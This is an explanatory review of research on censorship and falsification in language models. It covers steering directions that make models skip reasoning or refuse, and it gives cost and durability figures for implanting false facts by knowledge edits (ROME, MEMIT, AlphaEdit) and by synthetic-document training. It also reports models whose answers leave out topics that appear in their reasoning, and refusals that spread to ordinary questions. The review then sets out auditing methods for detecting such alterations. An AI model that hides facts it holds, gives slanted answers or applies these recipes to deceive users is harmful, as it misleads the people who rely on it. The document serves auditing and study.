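They gave each model 1,455 prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable, 500 harmless ones and 513 harmful ones:

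| Model size | Reasoning skipped, sensitive prompts | Reasoning skipped, harmless prompts | Refusals, sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 60% | 3% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 75% | 2% | 32% |
| 32 billion | 75% | 2% | 44% |

The models rarely skipped their reasoning on harmful prompts either, at most about 5% of the time. Skipping is therefore closely tied to politics, and general caution can't explain it.

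Depending on the model, 33% to 44% of all responses to sensitive prompts skipped the reasoning but contained no refusal phrase. These answers often followed the Chinese government's position, and a simple search for words such as "sorry" would miss them. The models tended to refuse prompts about controversial historical events or criticism of leaders, but more often answered without reasoning when a prompt challenged China's sovereignty.

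Skipped reasoning is also easy to measure, because it depends on the first token the model writes in the reasoning section. A single line break starts the reasoning, and a double line break ends it at once. Cyberey and Evans compute a score by subtracting the probability of the single break from that of the double one. A score of 1 means the model is certain to skip, and −1 means it is certain to reason. They find a direction by averaging the activations for different prompts, weighted by this score. Adding the direction makes the 7-billion-parameter model skip more often, and subtracting it makes the model reason.

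With the direction subtracted, the model listed reasons Tiananmen is taboo in China, including political suppression and government censorship. So the model contained at least some of the information it had withheld.

The model's answers on Taiwan are harder to interpret. Without steering, it skipped its reasoning and upheld the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. It reasoned normally and acknowledged that the matter is complex under moderate steering, and it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation under stronger steering. On a question like this, the choice of steering strength partly determines the answer, and no particular strength gives the "uncensored" one. Taiwan governs itself, but most countries do not formally recognise it as a state, so the strongest setting may have replaced one contested position with another.

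### Adding refusals and official views

The same methods can also make models refuse harmless requests. Cyberey and Evans found a refusal direction in each of eight ordinary chat models and added it while the models answered 300 harmless instructions. The average probability of refusal rose from at most 3% to at least 93% in six of the models, 69% in another and 47% in the last. For each model, they needed about 1,000 prompts to find candidate directions and 500 more to select the best one, and they did not train the model further.

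This takes few resources, but a model that refuses nearly everything is no use to a government or a company. García-Ferrero and colleagues tried to make Qwen3-Next-80B refuse only political questions, such as whether the EU would be better off without Ursula von der Leyen. The model already refused 25% of these. Steering raised the rate to nearly 50% with very little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest rise in refusals of general prompts. When they pushed for 100%, the model refused most general prompts as well. They suggest applying the steering only when a prompt matches certain patterns, which would make it more selective but add a step.

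Frank's follow-up paper reports a similar lack of precision. In some categories, adding the political direction to Qwen3-8B made it refuse up to 75% of the matched questions about other countries. The model never refused the questions paired with Hong Kong and Falun Gong, but gave slanted answers instead. Each category had only eight questions, but the contrast suggests that the same direction can produce either a refusal or a slanted answer, depending on the subject.

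Steering can also produce official framing directly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports that adding the party-alignment direction to Qwen3-8B made the model write propaganda about Tiananmen Square where it would normally have refused. The paper also reports a similar direction in a DeepSeek model. In Meta's Llama 3.1, adding a direction for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer into a strong claim of American superiority. The paper does not say whether these directions come from deliberate training or from the text the models learned from, so finding one is not evidence that a government asked for it.

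The official views spread to unrelated subjects. Adding the party-alignment direction made Qwen3-8B write about the party when asked about other countries. Adding narrower directions, for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and Chinese lending abroad, made it bring up those subjects in reply to a generic prompt. Users would probably notice this quickly, as they did when Grok began raising South Africa in unrelated conversations.

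A government that wanted selective falsification would need more control than any of these methods provides. Adding a direction changes a model's stance or its willingness to answer, but none of these experiments used one to make a model give a particular false account, such as describing a parade instead of the 1989 crackdown. Qwen3-8B produced false histories with Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, but these would not be useful to the Chinese government.

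## Experiments in implanting false facts, and what they cost

To make a model state a particular falsehood, developers have to suppress its old answer and teach it a new one. Researchers have tried this mostly with harmless claims, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris or that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. Most of them want to correct outdated facts or build test cases for AI safety, but their results also indicate how much work it would take to implant an official narrative.

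### Steering along a truth direction

A truth direction separates true statements from false ones in a model's activations. Researchers find one the same way they find a political direction, but from pairs of statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru". In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe to Llama 3.3 70B using only 200 general-knowledge questions.

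Steering along a truth direction t with strength α would change the activations h as follows:

h' = h + αt

Suppose t = (1, 0), and the probe classifies a statement as true if the first number in h is positive. If "cakes bake at 350°F" produces h = (2, 5), steering with α = −4 changes h to (−2, 5), so the probe classifies the statement as false.

The same shift would also push "Paris is in France" towards false, because the direction tracks truth in general. An operator could switch the steering on only for questions about baking, but it still wouldn't supply 450°F or any other replacement temperature. Slocum and colleagues used their direction only to read the model's activations. Steering along it looks like a poor way to falsify selected facts.

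### Editing one fact

A knowledge edit supplies the new answer. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one matrix W in a feed-forward network as a lookup table that maps a key k for the subject to the value Wk.

Meng and colleagues first looked for where to edit the model. They gave 1,000 factual prompts to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and added noise to the subject's name so that the model often could no longer produce the answer. They then restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from the activations just before the answer, the most important were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where the feed-forward networks contributed most of the effect.

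An edit then takes three steps:

1. To get the key, run the model on short texts that end with the subject, such as "Space Needle", and average the activations that enter W.
2. To get the new value v, search for a vector that makes "Paris" probable when it replaces W's normal output. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the building stays a building.
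3. Change W so that the key produces the new value:

W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the new value and the old one. The rest of the formula determines how much the change affects other keys. C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The old value Wk is (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1). C⁻¹k is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1. The formula therefore adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0) to W, so W' has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

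| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a similar subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit changes the output for its subject as intended and doesn't affect the unrelated key, but it also changes the output for the similar key. If (1, 0) represents the Space Needle, (0.6, 0.8) might represent another Seattle landmark, and the edit has shifted that landmark's stored location partway toward Paris.

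ROME uses C to reduce this damage by putting most of the change in directions that few other keys use. For any other key q, the edit adds the gap multiplied by (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). Suppose k = (1, 1). If C is the identity, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) each receive half of the gap. If ordinary text uses the second direction much more, so that C has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, (0, 1) receives only a tenth of the gap and (1, 0) receives nine tenths. The added matrix is always one column multiplied by one row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify edited layers.

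One edit to GPT-2 XL took about two seconds on a single GPU. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose, and applied each one to a fresh copy of the model. The false answer became more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time after editing, compared with 78.1% before. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements also made the false answer more probable, but the figure for neighbouring subjects fell to 40.4%.

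Some edits carried over to related facts. After an edit that put Liberty Island in Scotland, the model wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. But these edits work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris needs a second edit before it names the Space Needle when asked about Paris landmarks.

The model also invents details that nobody chose. When Meng and colleagues edited a model to say that Pierre Curie's field was medicine instead of physics, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. A government might find this inconvenient, since an official narrative usually has fixed details.

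### Editing thousands of facts

MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends ROME to many facts at once. It calculates one change for the whole batch and spreads it over several layers. For each layer the change is:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, R contains the differences between their new and old values, and C₀ summarises the existing keys. ROME forces each edited key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT allows small errors in the new facts to reduce errors in the old ones.

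MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, in 7.44 hours, or about 2.7 seconds per fact. Afterwards, the model rated the false answer more probable than the true one for 98.9% of the facts. The edits also affected neighbouring subjects that they were not meant to change. The share of tests on those subjects in which the true answer was more probable fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. After 10,000 edits in a row with ROME instead, the false answer was more probable for only 50.2% of the inserted facts, about the rate expected by chance.

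MEMIT works less well when it makes edits in sequence instead of in one large batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that later MEMIT edits made GPT-J lose some earlier ones, though only about a third as many as ROME edits did.

AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to prevent this by protecting a set of existing keys. It multiplies the change by a matrix P, chosen so that the result has no effect on any protected key. If K₀ contains the protected keys, then:

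(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the two-number example, AlphaEdit could protect the similar key (0.6, 0.8). If we leave out the term that keeps the change small, the edited matrix would have rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The subject (1, 0) still gets its new value (0, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) keeps its old one. But the unrelated key (0, 1), whose value ROME had not changed, now gives (0.75, 0.25). If we also protected (0, 1), no edit would be possible, because the two protected keys would use up both dimensions. Real layers have far more dimensions, but still a limited number.

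Fang and colleagues protected the keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts and made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. After editing, the model rated the false answer more likely than the true one for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% using MEMIT. For neighbouring subjects, it rated the true answer more likely only 67.9% of the time, down from 89.5% before editing, so protecting some keys evidently doesn't prevent damage to others.

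Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these figures and then kept editing:

| Edits so far | Llama 3 8B: false answer wins | Llama 3 8B: neighbours keep the true answer | GPT-J: false answer wins | GPT-J: neighbours keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
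| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

At 5,000 edits, both models scored about as well as guessing. GPT-J unexpectedly recovered by 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. Llama 3's other abilities did not recover. Its score on a reading test fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, and its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. Large numbers of edits can therefore disrupt a model's existing refusals.

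How well the method works also depends on the model. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B, where the false answer won 99.8% of the time after 2,000 edits, but largely failed on Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma 2, whose layers have a different structure.

Newer methods still work after far more edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares several methods on Llama 3 after 7,000 edits. On a scale from 0 to 1, MEMIT's success rate was 0.00, AlphaEdit's was 0.02 and MEMOIR's was 0.92. AlphaEdit's 0.02 can't be compared directly with the figures in the table above because the tests differ. CounterFact compares two possible answers, so a broken model still scores about 50%. The MEMOIR comparison uses another dataset, ZsRE, and probably requires the model to produce the answer itself, which a broken model almost never does.

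Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report up to 2 million edits with high accuracy in *UltraEdit*. Their method calculates each change from the model's activations and gradients in one step, without searching for v. It is over seven times faster than the previous best method and can edit a 7-billion-weight model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, still consider long sequences of weight edits unstable. Their alternative retrieves the new fact when a question arrives, adds it to the question and lowers the probability of the model's original answer.

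### Why success rates are too high

Many success rates for knowledge edits come from tests that are much easier than real use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on questions the model had originally answered wrongly, and let the edited model write its own answers. The methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

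Much of the difference comes from a practice called teacher forcing. In the usual test, the software feeds the model each correct token before the model predicts the next one. One question in the dataset is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the right answer is Horacio Coppola. A model that would have begun with the wrong name still gets credit for "Coppola", because the software has already supplied "Horacio". The software also cuts the output to the length of the right answer, which hides anything false the model would have added.

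The 38.5% average somewhat understates ROME's success rate, because it includes one method that succeeded only 1.2% of the time. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time on Llama 2 and 69.1% on Llama 3. But these results are for single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. After 1,000 edits in sequence, average success fell to about 10%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* did not cover AlphaEdit, MEMOIR or UltraEdit, so their high scores may also drop in realistic use.

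An official narrative about one event would need far fewer than 1,000 edits, so the collapse at large numbers of edits matters less to a government than to a company trying to keep a model up to date. A government has more reason to care whether a few dozen edits produce a coherent story.

### Training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning is closer to ordinary training. Slocum and colleagues begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. For the baking claim, this would include the reasons professionals prefer 450°F and the consequences for ovens and kitchens. A language model turns the description into thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers, then revises them. The researchers fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

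When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the same description, the model gave the false answer to direct questions about as often, but it applied the claim to related subjects much less. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no difference.

The false answer usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Waight and colleagues found a similar figure in their experiment with Chinese state media, where 6,400 scripted articles were enough to make Llama 2's answers more favourable to the government. But they measured a change in tone, while Slocum and colleagues measured whether the model stated a specific falsehood.

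### How deeply an implanted claim takes hold

Slocum and colleagues call their measure "belief depth". It describes how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining, and one can use the term without assuming that models have beliefs as people do. It has three parts:

- Generality: does the model apply the claim where nobody mentions it? They asked models to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
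- Robustness: does the claim survive a challenge? They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that supported the claim, and had a second model argue against it over four turns.
- Internal representation: does a truth probe classify the false claim as true and the original fact as false?

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, using three methods. One was prompting, for which they wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per claim and kept the best. Another was knowledge editing, for which they used AlphaEdit.

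| Test | Prompting | Knowledge edits | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Good | Poor | Good |
| Robustness | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Truth probe | Good | Poor | Good |

All of the "good" results are weaker for the least plausible claims. The probe result overstates how well prompting works, because a prompted model gives up the claim under pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents often argued back, citing details from the invented world. Letting a trained model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the claim either, and the model switched between the false and true answers in at most about 10% of its reasoning.

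The poor result for edits matters most for judging what it takes to implant a false fact. Slocum and colleagues broke each description into single-sentence claims and edited every one into the model. They also tried many wordings of each claim, which gave no consistent improvement. The model often picked up one aspect of the story without connecting it to the others.

The difficulty is partly that these edits need a short subject and a short answer. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the year, state and topic identifies it, but the key then reflects the whole phrase, so the edit attaches the new answer to that wording instead of to the amendment.

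### Why some claims stay brittle

Slocum and colleagues sorted their claims into four groups by plausibility. The most plausible claims are about events after the model's training data ends, such as a false report that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The second group contains false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour. The third contains technical errors that sound right, and the fourth contains claims that contradict basic knowledge, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

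The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Training on the new documents had added a claim without removing everything that conflicts with it, and a model's training data includes a lot about orbits and planets that fits only the inverse square law.

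False claims were harder to implant when the original model gave them a lower probability. That probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Training on more varied documents helped with the claims that were hardest to implant. For one implausible claim, the model gave the false answer 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

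None of the 24 claims tested was a government's version of a contested event, so applying the results to official narratives is guesswork. A wrong death toll for a little-known protest probably resembles the claim about the golfer, because it contradicts few other facts. A claim that nobody died in Beijing in June 1989 contradicts far more, including every account of the victims, the witnesses and the vigils, so it would probably be more brittle, especially in a model trained on a lot of foreign text. It would be easier to implant in a model whose developer had filtered out those accounts.

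Implanted claims were at least as durable in larger models as in smaller ones, across several model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The method worked especially well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned on invented conversations instead of documents. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may be better at detecting contradictions in what they have learned.

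### False facts in the prompt

Implanting facts with synthetic documents normally requires a new round of training for every claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this repeated training by training a model once to accept whatever facts its prompt contains.

The researchers generated roughly 500 documents for each of about 1,000 invented facts. Every training example put a fact in a marked section of the prompt and followed it with a document that assumed the fact was true. They then placed new facts in the same section and checked how the model, Qwen3-8B, used them. They counted an answer only if it followed the false fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt.

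In a separate test, they varied the number of training facts, with 100 documents for each. On simple questions about facts it had never seen, the model met the standard 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. Before training, the model sometimes went along with a false fact, but its answers almost always included the fact's source.

When a user said that reliable sources contradicted the answer, the model retracted these false facts more often than those implanted by ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. The results were also weaker for facts from two public datasets, which suggests that the training works better on facts written in its own style. A version that Sutradhar and Roger trained directly against their measure scored higher, but they warn that this makes the measure harder to trust.

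Sutradhar and Roger intend the method as a research tool and advise against using it in deployed models. But if it worked reliably in a chatbot, the developer would train the model once, and the operator could then change its account of an event by editing a line of the prompt, or give different users different accounts. Someone who downloaded the model would find no trace of any particular false claim, because the claims would exist only in the operator's prompts.

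### The cost compared with refusal training

None of these papers trained a model to refuse as a comparison, so the claim that altering facts is cheaper than refusal training has no direct test. The figures for implanting facts do allow a rough comparison:

| Method | Material | Time or cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, one fact | One statement | About 2 seconds of computing | Limited effect on related facts |
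| MEMIT, 10,000 facts | 10,000 statements | 7.44 hours | Changes neighbouring facts |
| Synthetic documents, one claim | 2,000 to 40,000 documents | About $4 to $80 to write them, plus training | Brittle for implausible claims |
| Facts in prompts | About 500,000 documents, once | One training run on four GPUs, then a line of text per fact | Gives way when users object |
| Refusal training | Prompts paired with refusals | No comparable measurement | Can spread to harmless questions |

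Slocum and colleagues paid $80 to generate 40,000 documents with a small commercial model, and a cheaper model would have cost $16. The $4 figure is an estimate for 2,000 documents at the price they paid per document.

Training costs more than writing the documents, but not much. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. The 40,000 documents contain about 20 million tokens. If the web pages mixed in with them contain as many, training a 70-billion-weight model takes 6 × 70 billion × 40 million, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. A modern GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 12 hours. The actual time depends on the hardware and the training method, but a small company could clearly afford it.

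Refusal training probably needs less material. Suppose a developer writes 2,000 questions about one event, each followed by a short refusal, at 100 tokens per example. That makes 200,000 tokens, or 1% of the tokens in the full recipe's synthetic documents. The 2,000 is a guess, based on Cyberey and Evans, who used about 1,500 prompts to find directions that made models refuse almost everything.

Refusals are also easier to keep consistent than a false history, because a model can decline related questions without contradicting itself, but any false answers it gives to them must be compatible.

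Both approaches have side effects on other subjects. When García-Ferrero and colleagues steered a model to refuse more political questions, it began to refuse ordinary ones too, and refusal training can have the same effect. Models trained on synthetic documents tend to bring up the implanted claim when it is barely relevant. Sutradhar and Roger also found that such models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, though the models' scores on three standard ability tests hardly changed.

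The claim that implanting falsehoods takes less work than teaching a model to refuse is therefore right about a single statement. An edit takes two seconds of computing, less than any useful refusal training, and the developer doesn't have to write thousands of examples. The claim is wrong about a consistent false history, at least with the methods in these experiments. A story with 20 people, places and dates might need 40 edits to cover both directions, which would take under two minutes at MEMIT's speed. But when Slocum and colleagues made linked edits of this kind, the results were not coherent. A developer who wanted a coherent story would have to train on documents, which probably takes more material and computing than teaching the model to refuse.

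The difference is small in absolute terms. At $80 each, the documents for 100 false claims would cost $8,000, which is trivial for a government or company that can run a national chatbot. Checking that the model repeats the claims consistently would probably cost more, because people who know the subject would have to read its answers. Cost is therefore a weak reason for such an organisation to prefer refusals. The rules it must follow or the risk of being caught are likely to matter more.

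### Knowledge edits in deployed models

There is no public record of a developer or government using knowledge edits to shape what a deployed model says. These experiments used research copies of open-weight models and implanted claims about landmarks, scientists and similar subjects. When outsiders have identified how a deployed chatbot was controlled, the method was simpler, such as Grok's system prompt or the filters on Chinese chatbot websites.

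The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. Developers rarely publish every step of post-training, and a single false answer looks the same whether it comes from an edit, fine-tuning or a gap in the training data. Anyone can edit an open-weight model and distribute the copy. But a developer who already trains models has little reason to rely on editing, which handles related questions badly, and would more likely change the training documents.

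## Detecting altered facts by questioning the model

Few outsiders can inspect a commercial chatbot's weights, so most auditors have to work from its answers. With enough questions, they can show that the model's account differs from independent evidence, and sometimes that the model has learned facts that it leaves out. They can rarely tell from the answers alone who caused the difference or at which stage of development.

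### What a count of refusals misses

Counting refusals is the easiest black-box audit, because a program can search the answers for phrases such as "I can't discuss that". But this misses most falsehoods. Casademunt and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on sensitive questions about China, chosen because the model often got them wrong. It refused about 6% of the time, but 37% of its responses contradicted at least one reference fact.

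A model that refuses less doesn't necessarily state fewer falsehoods. The researchers also tested a copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, from which other developers had removed the direction for refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell from 18% of responses to under 1%, but the share of responses with a falsehood rose from 45% to 58%. An auditor who counted only refusals would have judged the copy almost uncensored. They would make the same mistake about the newer Qwen models, which refuse less than their predecessors but follow the official framing more closely.

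### Finding the subjects a model avoids

Refusals can still show an auditor which subjects to examine. A fixed list of questions covers only the subjects somebody thought of in advance, so Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that searches for forbidden subjects without one. It writes the opening words of the model's reply so that the model continues with a list of sensitive subjects, then uses each new subject to prompt another list. The model writes six requests about each subject and tries to answer them. The program records the subject as forbidden if the model refuses at least half.

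The researchers first tried the program on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published the 36 subjects in its refusal training. The abstract reports that the search found 31 of them, though the breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model for a list found 28, so the search added little there, but it was much more useful on a 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. Direct questions did not reveal the subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, while the search found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, protests, Covid and censorship, among others.

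The search also exposed a problem in R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship. The full model answered questions about Tiananmen Square, but a compressed copy, which stored each weight with fewer digits to save computing power, refused them. Perplexity had tested the full model but was serving the compressed one to customers. It fixed the problem by April 2025. Auditors therefore need to test the version that people use.

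The method has two serious limits for finding altered facts. It detects only refusals, so it would miss a subject on which the model always gives a fluent false answer. It also requires a service that lets the auditor write the start of the model's reply, and most commercial services didn't allow this when Rager and colleagues wrote.

### Political refusals and safety refusals

Many politically sensitive prompts also call for violence or insult a group of people, so a model may refuse them for that reason rather than to protect an official narrative. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two kinds of refusal using 3,600 prompts. Half came from tweets that governments or the platform had removed, and half from a collection of prompts sensitive in China, which the researchers adapted to six countries.

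They put each prompt to seven models, then reduced it to its subject and asked only "Can you answer questions about" that subject. They count a refusal of the second, harmless question as censorship. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Refusals, full prompt | Refusals, subject only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 39% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 1% |
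| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 26% | 12% |

The 27% refusal rate for Llama 3.1 8B is unreliable because it covers only 13% of the model's responses in the second test. The other 87% were irrelevant or nonsensical. Refusals made up about 3% of all its responses.

The paper also interprets refusals inconsistently. Its introduction treats a fall in refusals as a sign of political censorship, on the grounds that the model had been refusing because of the politics, while its method section treats the remaining refusals as the censorship. Llama 3.3 70B is the worst of the five models on the first reading and the best on the second. The second reading seems more sensible, since a model that won't discuss a subject is clearly avoiding it. But a model can also censor without refusing, for example by answering questions about Tiananmen Square with a description of a parade. Yadav and colleagues exclude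 such cases because they study only explicit refusals.

Changing the country while keeping the request the same separates the possible reasons for a refusal more cleanly. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. Each request has three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, which differ only in the names of the cities and the government. If a model refuses to help with a petition in Shanghai but helps with the same petition in Atlanta, general caution can't explain the refusal.

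The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. They refused the versions about foreign and invented countries at about the same rate, so the effect is specific to China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. Political scientists have found that censors of Chinese social media similarly tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress posts that could mobilise people.

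Liu and colleagues got much weaker results from comparing models with one another. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them give a difference at least that large. When the researchers left out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference vanished. Testing one model on two versions of a request avoids this problem because the model stays the same.

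### Comparable events and other languages

The same idea works for factual questions, though real events never match as neatly as invented petitions. Besides the pair on Tiananmen and Kent State, Frank matches questions about Tibet with questions about Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco largely controls. To check the pairs, Frank asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash all 64 questions, and it answered both halves neutrally.

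Soldiers killed four people at Kent State, and the American government doesn't deny it. A model may be more accurate about Kent State simply because more people have written freely about it. Comparing matched events is therefore better for detecting differences in framing than for detecting missing facts. If a model's output describes one shooting as a tragedy and the other as a necessary measure, a shortage of sources is unlikely to explain the difference.

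Auditors can avoid the problem of unequal events by asking about the same event in several languages. In Yang and colleagues' tests of models that interpret images, prompts in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing, and the effect appeared in all nine models. If a model used official framing in 10% of its English answers (odds of 1 to 9), tripling the odds to 3 to 9 would give a rate of 25% in Chinese, not 30%.

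Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models openly refused less often and deflected more when asked in Chinese. A search for refusal phrases would miss these deflections.

However, a gap between languages doesn't prove that a model follows an official narrative. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused none of Frank's English questions and 3 of the 16 Chinese ones, the same as the Chinese model GLM-4. Models often receive less careful post-training in languages other than English, which could explain such a gap. A small gap doesn't rule out an official narrative either. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, is slanted in both languages.

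### Questions about a fact's consequences

An auditor can also ask about subjects connected to a false account and check whether the answers contradict it. If a model's answer is that nobody died in Beijing in June 1989, the auditor can ask why people in Hong Kong held candlelight vigils every June. That question doesn't mention deaths, so training aimed at direct questions about deaths may not cover it.

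How well this works should depend on how the fact was altered. In tests of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues found that models seldom applied facts implanted by knowledge edits to related subjects, whereas facts implanted through synthetic documents carried over well. To use invented numbers, suppose that each indirect question has a 30% chance of exposing an edit, independently of the others. Ten questions would expose it 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If synthetic documents reduced the chance to 3% per question, ten questions would expose the alteration only 26% of the time, and an auditor might need hundreds of questions to find a carefully constructed story.

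Indirect wording doesn't guarantee a true answer either. Casademunt and colleagues instructed the model that wrote their questions to prefer indirect references, and the Qwen models still gave many false answers. Ordinary models also contradict themselves, so the auditor needs a comparison set of questions about an event that nobody has a reason to falsify. A high rate of contradictions is weak evidence of altered facts unless it exceeds the rate for that event.

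### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

If a model shows its reasoning, an auditor can compare that reasoning with the final answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* applies this method to DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a website that archives censored Chinese articles, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. They also asked for comments on 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the Maui wildfires.

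Only 12 of the 646 topics led to an error message or a blank response. For another 72, the 11.1% mentioned earlier, the topic's keywords appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its answer. Neither happened with the 20 unrelated topics. These 72 topics mostly concerned criticism of the government or calls for collective action.

This test catches only answers that abandon the subject completely. An answer that names Tiananmen Square but describes a parade would pass. The researchers therefore added a finer comparison. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. On topics about specific events, words such as "transparency", "fact" and "policy" often appeared in V3's version but not in R1's.

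That finding is harder to interpret. The missing words also included "dimension", "objective" and "core", which a model typically uses when planning an essay's structure. V3 may simply have repeated the planning language it received. V3 comes from the same company and must follow the same rules, so its version is a poor standard for an uncensored answer.

The comparison fails if the reasoning is already slanted. About a quarter of the historical topics triggered censorship, yet R1's answers on history closely resembled V3's. The researchers suggest the reasoning may have drifted from the question too. An operator can also hide the reasoning from users, and some DeepSeek models skip it on sensitive subjects.

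### Bringing out facts that a model withholds

Casademunt and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether elicitation can recover facts that a model leaves out or contradicts. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and Liu Xiaobo. Qwen3-32B answered each one five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used 10 to tune their methods and tested them on the other 90. The error rates are therefore much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation, even about China.

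To get reference facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and used GPT-5.2 to split the answers into single claims. They kept a claim if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. This left more than 1,500 facts. For example, one fact for the question of why the police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008 is that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform.

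The models then answered every question ten times, and Gemini checked each answer against the list of facts. A fact counted as recovered if the ten answers mentioned it more often than they contradicted it. A single answer from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the facts on average, while ten answers together recovered 69%.

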